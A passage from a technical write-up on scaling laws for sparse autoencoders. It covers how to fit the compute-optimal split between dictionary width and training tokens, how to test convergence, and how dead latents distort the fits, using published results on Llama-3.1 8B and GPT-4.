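| Equal-compute slices | Several widths per budget, on both sides of the optimum | Grids that drift off centre as the budget grows |
| Parametric loss surface | Varied widths and token counts, in any combination | A formula that does not fit |

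The lower envelope, the lowest loss at each budget, requires no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it limits the best width to those the researcher trained. It also favours runs with a lucky random start.

With equal-compute slices, the researcher plots loss against log n separately for each compute budget, fits a parabola, and takes its lowest point as the best width for that budget. The researcher then fits a power law to the best widths across budgets. Each parabola needs at least three widths, and more if the runs are noisy.

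The acceptable amount of noise depends on how flat the loss is around its minimum, and OpenAI's curve suggests that it is very flat. If loss falls equally fast with width and with tokens, OpenAI's compute exponent of −0.084 implies −0.168 for each. Doubling the optimal width and halving the tokens would then multiply the reducible loss by (2^0.168 + 2^−0.168)/2, or 1.007. At the top of OpenAI's range, that is a difference of 0.001 in normalised MSE. Choosing the wrong width therefore barely raises the loss at that budget, but random variation of the same size could move the apparent optimum by a factor of two and distort the exponent fitted to the optima. Repeating some runs with different random seeds would measure this variation. Koriagin and colleagues trained each configuration in their main grid only once.

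The parabola also causes errors unrelated to noise. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the slice method on artificial data with a known answer. When loss fell at different rates with size and with data, the fitted minimum was off by a constant factor, so the exponent was correct but the predicted sizes were wrong. For the published Chinchilla surface, this error was 0.3 percent when the grid ran from half to twice the optimum and 4.1 percent when it ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Koriagin and colleagues' fitted surface has nearly equal exponents for width and data, so this error would probably be small for a dictionary like theirs.

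A grid that drifts off centre as the budget grows is more dangerous than one with a constant offset, because the drift changes the fitted exponent. Czech and colleagues centred the grid correctly at the smallest budget and let it drift to three times the optimum at the largest. On a strongly lopsided loss surface, this produced errors of up to 35 percent in the token count predicted for 1,000 times the largest budget. An SAE sweep that uses the same four or five widths at every budget drifts in this way because the optimal width grows with the budget. Shifting the grid upwards with the budget avoids the problem.

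The third method fits one formula to all the runs at once, usually:

L = e + A/n^α + B/T^β

The runs used to fit a surface don't need to share a compute budget. Fitting the surface's five parameters together is reputed to be unstable, but Czech and colleagues show that most of the difficulty is avoidable. For any given α and β, ordinary linear regression gives the best e, A and B, so the search only has to cover α and β. Koriagin and colleagues fitted their surface in a similar way.

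The choice between slices and a surface can matter at scale. Czech and colleagues applied both methods to data from Meta's Llama 3 study, and for the largest model the optimal token count was about 60 percent higher with the slices than with the surface. If the surface fit is right, using the higher count would waste 6.5 percent of the compute. The two methods nearly agreed after the team removed slices that were off centre or had too little curvature. Since the same runs can feed both methods, a researcher may as well use both and treat a large disagreement as a sign of a badly placed grid.

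### Test the fit on a larger run

A close fit to the sweep is weak evidence that the trend continues beyond it. When Schaipp held out the largest token budget for each model size and refitted a simple power law for the best batch size, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47. An SAE researcher can run the same check by dropping the largest budget, refitting, and seeing how much p changes.

Training a new run beyond the sweep is a better test still. Porian and colleagues chose the model size, learning rate and batch size for a run with about three times their largest budget, and its loss matched the predicted trend. Predicting results at a budget in the middle of the range is an easier test. Koriagin and colleagues did so at 640 million tokens, with a typical error of 0.003 in explained variance. They also predicted results for their widest dictionary from the three narrower ones. The prediction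 was accurate at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurate at smaller budgets, where the dictionary was undertrained. This matters because compute-optimal runs usually stop well before convergence, so a sweep most needs to be accurate for undertrained dictionaries.

The loss is so flat near the optimum that a dictionary can match the predicted loss even if the predicted width is wrong. To test the width, the researcher has to train at least two more dictionaries at the larger budget, including ones at a quarter and four times the predicted width, and check that both have a higher loss.

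## From a fitted loss surface to a width and a token count

A loss surface of the form L = e + A/n^α + B/T^β predicts the loss for any width n and token count T, so it determines the best split of any compute budget between the two. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla study, introduced this surface for language models and derived the split from it. The coefficients that Koriagin and colleagues fitted for sparse autoencoders are enough to calculate a width and a token count for a given budget.

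### Deriving the best split

The constant e is the same for every run, so only the other two terms affect the choice. The width term A·n^(−α) is the loss from having too few latents, and the token term B·T^(−β) is the loss from stopping too early. A fixed budget C fixes the product P = n·T, which equals C/(12·d) for dense training.

Suppose a researcher makes the dictionary 1 percent wider and trains it on 1 percent fewer tokens. The width term falls by about α percent of its value, and the token term rises by about β percent of its value. The change is worthwhile as long as the fall is larger than the rise. At the best split the two are equal:

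α·A·n^(−α) = β·B·T^(−β)

Substituting T = P/n gives n^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·P^β, and therefore:

n = G·P^(β/(α+β))

T = (1/G)·P^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

P is proportional to compute, so the width exponent p is β/(α+β). The two exponents add up to one, as the cost formula requires.

A large β makes the best width grow faster, even though β describes tokens. When β is large, the token term shrinks quickly as training gets longer, so a small increase in T keeps the two terms in balance and most of the extra compute can go into width.

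A and B affect only G, so an error in their ratio multiplies the recommended width by the same factor at every budget. But the effect of an error in α or β grows as the budget moves away from the measured range.

### The surface for Llama-3.1 8B

Koriagin and colleagues fitted their surface to 96 runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. All of them used BatchTopK, a version of TopK in which the number of active latents can vary from token to token and only the average, here 32, is fixed. The runs cover four widths, three token counts and eight levels of data reuse. For activations that the optimiser sees only once, the fit is:

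EV = 0.760 − 0.328·n^(−0.486) − 0.440·T^(−0.477)

(For runs that reuse data, a smaller effective token count takes the place of T.)

The paper doesn't give the units of n and T, but they are almost certainly thousands of latents and millions of tokens. With those units, the formula gives an explained variance of 0.661 for 16,384 latents and 1.28 billion tokens, where the best run reached 0.653. If n and T were plain counts, it would give 0.757. With n in thousands and T in millions, the typical error over the twelve combinations of width and token count is 0.006, close to the 0.005 that Koriagin and colleagues report for all 96 runs.

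Koriagin and colleagues used the surface to decide how many activations to store. They did not derive a compute split from it, so the allocation below is a calculation from their coefficients and not one of their findings. The exponents come out at 0.477/0.963 = 0.495 for width and 0.486/0.963 = 0.505 for tokens, which is nearly equal growth. With n in thousands, T in millions and P in billions:

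n = 0.75·P^0.495

T = 1.33·P^0.505

At d = 4,096, a budget of 10^18 operations gives a P of about 20.3 trillion. The best split is about 102,000 latents and 199 million tokens, or a little over 1,900 tokens per latent. This ratio rises by about 2 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. Sparse kernels make P about six times as large for the same budget, which would multiply both the width and the token count by about 2.4.

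The surface is very flat around this optimum:

| Latents | Training tokens | Tokens per latent | Fitted EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.28 billion | 78,000 | 0.661 |
| 32,768 | 640 million | 19,500 | 0.680 |
| 65,536 | 320 million | 4,900 | 0.689 |
| 102,000 | 199 million | 1,900 | 0.690 |
| 131,072 | 160 million | 1,200 | 0.690 |
| 262,144 | 80 million | 300 | 0.684 |

According to the fit, choosing 65,536 latents instead of 102,000 lowers explained variance by about 0.001. Every width from about 48,000 to 220,000 comes within 0.005 of the best explained variance, and the fit's typical error is also 0.005. So even if the fit had no other problems, we could only use it to estimate the best width to within a factor of about two in either direction.

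Along the optimal split, the distance to the ceiling of 0.760 shrinks as compute to the power −0.24, so halving it takes about 18 times the compute. On OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, halving the distance takes about 3,800 times the compute. Much of this difference probably comes from the ceilings, because fitting the same measurements with a lower ceiling requires steeper exponents. OpenAI's irreducible loss of 0.09 corresponds to a ceiling of 0.91. The ceiling of 0.760 is an extrapolation, since the best run in the grid reached 0.720.

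### Comparing the surface with the runs

For the three equal-compute pairs in the grid, the surface correctly predicts that the wider, shorter run does better, but it underestimates the gain:

| Compute | Change in latents | Change in tokens per latent | Measured gain in EV | Fitted gain in EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10^18 | 16,384 to 32,768 | 78,000 to 19,500 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 2×10^18 | 32,768 to 65,536 | 39,000 to 9,800 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
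| 4×10^18 | 65,536 to 131,072 | 19,500 to 4,900 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

These pairs are good evidence against training a narrow dictionary for a very long time, but they can't confirm an optimum of 1,900 tokens per latent, because none of them uses fewer than 4,900.

One combination in the grid, 65,536 latents trained on 128 million tokens (1,950 per latent), is almost exactly at the predicted optimum. It takes about 4×10^17 operations. The surface predicts an explained variance of 0.674, but the best run reached 0.665. The same compute could train a dictionary of 32,768 latents on 256 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues didn't test that combination, but dictionaries of that width reached 0.661 at 128 million tokens and 0.680 at 640 million. Linear interpolation in the logarithm of the token count gives 0.669 at 256 million, and the true value is probably higher because the gains flatten as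 training goes on. At this budget, the narrower dictionary would probably have explained more variance than the one at the predicted optimum.

The same interpolation at 10^18 operations gives about 0.685 for 65,536 latents and 0.678 for 131,072, compared with a measured 0.680 for 32,768. The best width at that budget therefore looks closer to 65,000 than to 102,000, with roughly 5,000 tokens per latent. The fitted value of 0.690 for 131,072 latents is probably about 0.01 too high.

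Subtracting the measured explained variance from the fitted value at all twelve combinations shows where the surface goes wrong. A positive number means that the fit is too optimistic:

| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | −0.007 | +0.003 | +0.008 |
| 32,768 | −0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| 65,536 | +0.009 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| 131,072 | +0.013 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

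The largest error is for the widest dictionary on the shortest run, where the fit gives 0.686 and the best run reached 0.673. The fit is also too optimistic for narrow dictionaries with long training, and too pessimistic where width and tokens are both small or both large. It therefore overrates unbalanced choices of width and tokens, so the real optimum is probably sharper than the fitted one.

### Width and tokens interact

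This pattern of errors follows from adding the two terms. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out for language models, an additive surface implies that the gap in loss between two model sizes is the same however much data they train on. Under the SAE surface, going from 16,384 to 131,072 latents should add 0.054 to explained variance at every token count. The measured gain was 0.034 at 128 million tokens, 0.059 at 640 million and 0.067 at 1.28 billion.

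The benefit of longer training varies with width in the same way. The surface predicts a gain of 0.006 at every width from increasing training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. The measured gains were 0.0008 and 0.0007 for the two narrower dictionaries, 0.0035 for 65,536 latents and 0.0087 for 131,072. A plausible reason is that rare features seldom appear in a short run.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, found the same saddle-shaped errors in language models and proposed a surface that allows for them:

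L = e + (A/n^α + B/T^β)^κ

Here n is the size of the language model. When κ is 1, this is the additive surface. When κ is below 1, increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. Their fits gave κ between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large grids of runs. On the grid they trained themselves, the average error for runs well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a similar κ, about 0.41. The interaction was weaker on the original Chinchilla measurements, where κ was about 0.77 and the coupled surface predicted little better than the additive one.

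The formulas for n and T still hold with the outer power κ, because whatever minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises the whole expression. But including κ changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β, and therefore the recommended split. On one of the two grids, the optimum from the additive surface was about 380 tokens per parameter at a budget roughly ten times that of the largest run. The coupled surface, and two estimates that assume no formula, gave 20 to 40. Under the coupled fit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell with compute on that grid and rose on the other. So knowing that there is an interaction isn't enough to tell whether the additive surface puts p too high or too low.

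Part of the interaction may also come from the training recipe. Videau and colleagues warn that badly tuned runs can weaken the measured interaction or shift the apparent best ratio. Koriagin and colleagues used one peak learning rate and batches of 4,096 activations throughout, so a run on 128 million tokens had only 31,250 steps. If wide dictionaries needed a different learning rate to make good use of so few steps, some of the error in the bottom left corner of the table reflects tuning. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that their fitting errors come from undertraining and from the difficulty of matching a smooth formula to the steep curves they measured when runs reused very little data many times.

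### How firmly the runs determine the exponent

Only 12 of the 96 runs used each activation once. The other 84 reused data and had a large influence on the token exponent of 0.477, but the 12 are the most relevant to choosing between width and fresh tokens.

A least-squares fit of the additive formula to the best run at each of the twelve combinations gives quite different exponents, about 0.61 for width and 0.97 for tokens. At 10^18 operations, the recommendation changes moderately, to about 80,000 latents and 250 million tokens. But p rises from 0.495 to about 0.6, so the two recommendations would differ more at larger budgets. At 10^20 operations, the published coefficients give about 1.0 million latents and the refit gives about 1.4 million.

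The refit is no more trustworthy than the published coefficients, because three token counts are barely enough to estimate a token exponent. If the average explained variance at 640 million tokens were 0.001 lower, the refitted p would be 0.55, and if it were 0.001 higher, p would be 0.67. With only one run per configuration, a shift of that size could easily be noise. Templeton and colleagues' finding for Claude 3 Sonnet implies that p is above one half, which agrees with the refit but not with the published coefficients. Still, these twelve numbers are too few to show which fit is right.

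Even in much larger studies, the exponent p is somewhat uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla surface to 240 language-model runs reconstructed from a published figure, and estimated a standard error of 0.018 for p. The largest model in those runs was more than 200 times the size of the smallest, whereas the widest SAE in the grid is 8 times as wide as the narrowest, so the standard error for SAEs is probably larger.

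Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the original fit was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for p, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Their fitting software had stopped before it reached the minimum, and the resulting coefficients implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected coefficients imply about 20, in line with the other two methods in the Chinchilla study. Rounding added further error, since cutting the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Rounding affects the SAE coefficients less. With T in millions, rounding the token exponent changes its term by less than half a percent within the measured range.

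The best width and token count can also remain uncertain even when the fit reaches its minimum error. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial data set on which two additive surfaces both came within 1 percent of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the largest training budget, the surfaces' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. An SAE researcher can do this with little compute by keeping every pair of α and β that fits nearly as well as the best one and calculating the recommended width for each.

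The choice of runs can narrow this range. Suppose that every run in a sweep has the same number r of tokens per latent, and that α equals β. The two terms then merge into (A + B·r^(−α))·n^(−α). The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, and the best split depends on the ratio of A to B. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains severe when the exponents are close but not equal, as the published SAE exponents are. In its experiments with small language models, sweeps that did not keep to fixed ratios gave better predictions than sweeps that did in 97 percent of comparisons. A researcher who used one rule-of-thumb ratio for every pilot run would face the worst form of this problem. The SAE grid avoids it by covering ratios from about 980 to 78,000 tokens per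 latent.

### Using the surface for another dictionary

The held-out tests support interpolation within the grid more than extrapolation to wider dictionaries. For wider dictionaries, the predictions were least accurate at small token counts, which a compute-optimal run would use.

Koriagin and colleagues also tested whether the surface transfers to layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and to three sizes of Qwen3. They kept the shape of the curve, refitted its level, and obtained errors below 0.001. But all these runs used 32,768 latents and 1.28 billion tokens, and only the amount of data reuse varied. The tests therefore do not show whether the width exponent, or the balance between width and tokens, is the same in another layer or model.

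With the published exponents, doubling B relative to A multiplies the best number of tokens per latent by 2^(2/0.963), or about 4.2. A new subject model whose features are slightly harder to learn could therefore need several times as many tokens per latent, even with the same α and β.

Changing the sparsity could also change the exponents. Gao and colleagues found that converged loss falls more steeply with width at larger k, which suggests a larger α. If β stayed the same, p would be smaller, and a larger share of any extra compute should go into tokens.

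For a similar layer and sparsity, the surface can still provide a starting point. At 10^19 operations, its predicted optimum is about 320,000 latents and 635 million tokens. Keeping the ratio of 4,900 tokens per latent that looked better at 10^18 gives about 204,000 latents and 1 billion tokens. This second choice is safer, because its predicted explained variance is only 0.001 lower and the surface tends to overrate wide dictionaries on short runs. Both dictionaries are wider than any in the grid, so before a run of this size it would be worth training a few smaller ones on the new subject model, at ratios from about 1,000 to 20,000 tokens per latent.

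## Deciding when a dictionary has converged

A compute-optimal run ends while more tokens would still lower the loss, because using part of the extra compute to widen the dictionary would lower it further. The remaining improvement can be large. On the surface that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1 8B, the best split at 10^18 operations was about 102,000 latents and 199 million tokens. The width term and the token term each reduced explained variance by about 0.035. Training the same dictionary on unlimited tokens would recover the token term's 0.035.

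### OpenAI's case for training longer

Gao and colleagues call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People usually train a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to aim for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. But they train an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them.

The other objection is that error is not comparable across widths. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, the choice of active latents can carry about 330 bits of information at 16,384 latents and about 426 bits at 131,072. A wider dictionary therefore has an easier task, and its lower error doesn't necessarily mean its latents are better. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by holding a latent for every direction in the space, but those latents would explain nothing.

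The alternative is to train a dictionary of each width N until its loss stops falling, to within some tolerance ε, which gives the converged loss L(N). Gao and colleagues treat L(N) as a bound on what their method can achieve when compute is not a constraint. In practice, they recommend a token budget between the compute-optimal one and the converged one, but give no formula for it.

Training to convergence doesn't make the comparison between widths fair, because the converged loss L(N) also falls with width for the same reason. A convergence criterion can determine how long to train a dictionary, but the width has to be chosen on other grounds.

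The Llama surface gives a rough estimate of how much explained variance is lost by choosing an intermediate token budget. Bringing the token term for 102,000 latents down to 0.005 would take about 12 billion tokens, 60 times the compute-optimal number and far beyond the 1.28 billion that the runs cover. Halfway between the compute-optimal number and 12 billion on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5 billion tokens, where the predicted explained variance is 0.712. The best split of the same compute, 281,000 latents and 560 million tokens, would reach 0.717. If the surface is roughly right, training the 102,000 latents on almost eight times their compute-optimal number of tokens gives an explained variance only 0.005 below that of the best split, which seems worthwhile for anyone who cares about the latents.

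### Stopping tests and what they miss

The simplest test is whether the loss has stopped falling. For example, a researcher could call a dictionary converged if doubling its tokens adds less than 0.005 to explained variance. By this rule, 640 million tokens were enough for three of the four widths that Koriagin and colleagues trained, but not for the fourth, 131,072 latents. With a tolerance of 0.0025, the 65,536-latent dictionary also fails, and with 0.01 all four pass. A convergence claim therefore means little without its tolerance, and Gao and colleagues don't publish theirs.

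Even when the latest doubling of training tokens brings only a small gain, further doublings can also add a larger total. If gains shrink as T^(−0.477), the token exponent of the Llama surface, each doubling adds about 72 percent as much as the one before, and all later doublings combined add 2.5 times the latest gain. A dictionary that just meets a threshold of 0.005 per doubling could therefore still be almost 0.013 short of its limit.

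Another test is whether the number of live latents has stopped changing. In OpenAI's experiments with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training, as long as training used at least one of OpenAI's two main measures against dead latents. A count that is still changing is good evidence that training is unfinished.

A steady count of dead latents is weak evidence that a dictionary has converged. A latent counts as live if it activated even once in the last ten million tokens, and one activation is far too few to show that its direction has settled. The count can also stay constant while some latents die and others revive. A latent that activates on average once in ten million tokens has a 37 percent probability of being counted as dead in any one window, just by chance. Gao and colleagues noticed, anecdotally, that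 dead latents became fewer when they lowered the learning rate of a compute-optimal run, so a count that is steady at one rate may not be final.

The strictest test of convergence is whether an independent run learns the same latents. The researcher trains a second dictionary from a different random start, pairs each latent with its closest counterpart, and counts the pairs whose directions nearly match. This test compares the latents themselves, but it at least doubles the compute.

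A dictionary may never pass a convergence test that requires its latents to recur across random starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained from different random starts shared only 30 percent of their latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recurrence rose along an S-shaped curve with more training tokens at k = 64 and k = 128, but stayed near zero at k = 256 for every token count.

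More training does not always make latents recur across runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a run on part of the data will eventually find the same latents as a run on all of it, but only under several conditions, one of which is that every best solution contains the same set of latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, show how this condition can fail in a synthetic model, where different runs find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different latents. Tracking how recurrence changes with training tokens is therefore more useful than requiring it to reach a fixed level. The dictionary is undertrained if recurrence is still rising, but further tokens may not help if it has levelled off well below 100 percent.

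### How many tokens convergence takes

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the loss test and found that the tokens needed for convergence grow with dictionary width n, approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. A GPT-4 dictionary twice as wide therefore needs about 1.57 times as many tokens, which is about a fifth fewer per latent.

The exponent also determines how width and tokens grow when someone trains every dictionary to convergence. Compute is proportional to n·T, so for GPT-4:

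C ∝ n · n^0.65 = n^1.65

n ∝ C^(1/1.65) ≈ C^0.61

T ∝ C^(0.65/1.65) ≈ C^0.39

Ten times the compute is enough to train a dictionary about 4 times as wide to convergence, using 2.5 times as many tokens. For GPT-2 small, the converged width grows as compute to the power 0.625, and the number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.375. These exponents resemble Anthropic's finding that the best width grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps, but they describe the compute needed for each width to converge, not the best way to split a given compute budget.

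The fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the team tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the token count depends on the learning rate. If the true exponent for tokens were 0.5 or 0.8 instead of 0.65, the width exponent would be 0.67 or 0.56.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, the number of tokens needed for convergence depended strongly on the learning rate. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, at seven learning rates each, and the dictionaries took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens to converge. The slowest width, presumably the largest, took 7.9 billion tokens at the lowest rate and 2.0 billion at the highest. If the other counts also rise with width, a power law relating tokens to width has an exponent of about 0.55 at the lowest rate and 0.24 at the highest. Wide dictionaries need lower learning rates, so some of the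 growth in tokens probably comes from slower learning rather than from the features themselves.

Absolute token counts are even harder to reuse, because the number of updates they provide depends on the batch size. With OpenAI's usual batches of 131,072 tokens, 2 billion tokens amount to about 15,000 updates, while Koriagin and colleagues made 312,500 updates with 1.28 billion tokens. OpenAI also found that earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens.

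The additive Llama surface is no help here, because it wrongly implies that every width converges after the same number of tokens.

### Why a wider dictionary needs more tokens

In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss on each token trains only the k latents that are active on it. Over T tokens, the average latent in a dictionary of n is therefore active k·T/n times. For the Llama dictionaries with k = 32, this average ranges from 31,250 activations (131,072 latents trained on 128 million tokens) to 2.5 million (16,384 latents trained on 1.28 billion tokens).

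Suppose that every latent needs at least τ activations before it settles. The rarest latent can't be active more often than the average one, so k·T/n has to be at least τ:

T ≥ τ·n / k

Under this assumption, tokens have to grow at least in proportion to width, however the activations are distributed.

If some features are much rarer than others, the requirement is steeper. Suppose that the feature of rank r, counting from the most common, has a frequency proportional to r^(−(1+a)), where a is positive. Doubling the number of latents n then makes the rarest one 2^(1+a) times as rare, so T has to grow as n^(1+a) to keep that latent's number of activations constant. Since compute C is proportional to n·T, width can grow only as C^(1/(2+a)), which is slower than the square root of compute. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses the same argument for the separate pieces of knowledge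 that a language model learns.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, provide a way to estimate a. They adapt a model from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, and treat training as allocating latents among features. In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent reconstructs it perfectly. The best dictionary of n latents then gives one to each of the n most common features. Its remaining loss comes from the rarer features, whose combined frequency falls as n^(−a). So the exponent that links converged loss to width should be the same a that determines how quickly features become rare.

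For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula in which the part of the converged loss that shrinks with width has an exponent of −0.017 − 0.042·ln k. That gives −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128. The firing-count argument turns these and the other published exponents into token requirements:

| Source of the exponent | a | Tokens needed | Affordable width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, k = 32 | 0.16 | n^1.16 | C^0.46 |
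| GPT-4, k = 128 | 0.22 | n^1.22 | C^0.45 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.26 | n^1.26 | C^0.44 |
| Llama-3.1 8B surface | 0.49 | n^1.49 | C^0.40 |
| OpenAI's loss test on GPT-4 | not used | n^0.65 | C^0.61 |

Activation frequencies give a more direct estimate of a. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by frequency and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between ranks 100 and 10,000. They take these slopes to suggest that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+a), so a would be less than zero. Frequencies would then fall so slowly that the rarest latent's frequency is a fixed fraction of the average, and T would grow in proportion to n. The measured range excludes the rarest latents, where frequencies may well fall faster.

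Feature manifolds could change the token requirement. A manifold here is a feature with several dimensions, such as position on a circle, and many latents can share it by each covering a small part. If the loss on such a feature falls slowly as latents are added, the best dictionary puts most of its latents on common manifolds instead of rare features, and the token requirement grows more slowly than n^(1+a), but still at least linearly. In one simulation, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the strength of a synthetic feature vary, as it does in real models, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, so the simple model with one latent per feature may be adequate. *The Geometric Wall* found that the width exponent varies from layer to layer with the geometry of the activations,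 so one value of a is unlikely to fit every layer.

### Why the measured law grows more slowly

All these arguments give an exponent of at least 1, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured about 0.6. They say that their law must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would approach zero. One small exception they mention is that an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their starting weights is already optimal before training, though this effect appears too slowly to matter at realistic widths.

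The average latent could be a long way from the break. At 65,536 latents and k = 32, even 2 billion tokens give it about a million activations. Under the n^0.65 law, that number falls by a factor of only 7 at 16 million latents. Rare latents are more vulnerable, because one that appears once in ten million tokens gets only about 200 examples from the same 2 billion.

The loss test might pass too early because rare latents hardly affect the average loss. If a million latents each activate once in ten million tokens, and each accounts for 1/32 of the variance when active, losing all of them would raise normalised MSE by only 0.003.

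The one-latent model shows how many latents a loss test could overlook. Suppose that training has learned the m most common features and left the rest of the n latents useless. The loss that shrinks with width is then (n/m)^a times its converged value. Using OpenAI's GPT-4 fit at k = 32 and a tolerance of 0.005 in normalised MSE:

| Latents | Converged loss above the floor | Latents that could be missing |
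|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.43 | 7% |
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 18% |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 26% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the widths in the fit. A fixed tolerance misses a larger share of the dictionary as width increases, so the apparent token requirement grows more slowly. But the effect is small, lowering the exponent from 1.16 to about 1.14 between 2,048 and 65,536 latents. Even a tolerance of 0.05, which is too loose for most purposes, gives an exponent of about 1.0. A dictionary can therefore look converged while many rare latents are untrained, but this doesn't explain an exponent of 0.65.

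The assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency may be the one that is wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this assumption usually underestimates how quickly a neural network's loss falls with training steps. It proposes another model, which it describes as closer to published results, in which loss falls equally fast with steps and with size. For an SAE, equal exponents would mean that T grows in proportion to n, which is closer to OpenAI's law but still too steep.

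The optimiser could explain the rest. OpenAI used Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. For a latent active on a fraction f of tokens, the average gradient is proportional to f. If the gradients are mostly noise, their typical size is proportional to √f. Each update is then proportional to √f, and learning time is proportional to 1/√f instead of 1/f. Tokens to convergence would grow as n^((1+a)/2), which gives exponents of 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-4, where OpenAI measured 0.65, and 0.63 for GPT-2 small, where it measured 0.6. This is a conjecture, and the fits are so noisy that the agreement could be a coincidence. This scaling would also have to fail at some width, because an optimiser needs at least one example of a feature to learn it.

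Experiments on real dictionaries support the weaker claim that loss gives little information about rare latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recur across runs carry most of the reconstruction signal, while the others mostly activate rarely and have little effect individually. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a Gemma-2-2B dictionary trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, although only 29 percent of its latents closely matched the reference.

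That second comparison probably exaggerates how close the reconstruction was. It measures the subject model's predictions against a baseline with the activations set to zero, and Gao and colleagues warn that even poor dictionaries score well this way. Their 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2 percent, yet inserting it into GPT-4 worsened predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

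The team tested whether single latents in the same dictionary could predict the answers to 61 classification tasks, such as sentiment and language identification. Latents that could do so started to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. A much shorter run at this width would probably not have produced them, whatever its loss curve looked like.

A researcher can guard against this by adding a minimum number of activations to the loss test. If the rarest feature of interest appears with frequency f and a latent needs τ examples, the run needs at least τ/f tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 12 million live latents and tended to contain concepts that appear about once in 12 million tokens. A thousand examples of each would take 12 billion tokens. τ is uncertain, but a researcher can estimate it in a pilot run by grouping latents by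 how many times they have been active so far, comparing their decoder directions at two checkpoints, and finding the count above which the directions barely move. Both checkpoints should come from before any learning-rate decay, because a falling rate slows changes in every latent, including those that have not finished learning.

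## How dead latents distort the fits

A latent that never activates adds nothing to the reconstruction, but it takes almost as much compute as one that does, because the encoder computes all n latents on every token. A scaling fit on total width therefore mixes how much extra latents lower the loss with how many of them are active under the training recipe.

### How latents die

A TopK SAE's reconstruction loss trains only the active latents, so a latent that never ranks among the top k can't move towards a more useful direction. It can become active again only if something else in the network changes.

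Many latents can be in this position before training starts, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show. Let w be a latent's encoder direction and μ the average activation vector. The latent's input on a token splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every token, and only the other term depends on the token. In some models a few dimensions hold large, nearly constant values, so w·μ dominates. Latents that point away from the mean then never activate, while those that point strongly towards it are selected on every token.

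Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For large γ, the share of latents that never reach the top k in 100,000 samples is approximately:

dead share ≈ Φ(t − 4.26/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold t rises with width when k is fixed, because each latent competes with more others. At γ = 4 and k = 32, the formula gives about 560 live latents out of 16,384, and about 1,700 out of 1,048,576. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide therefore only about triples the number of latents that start out live.

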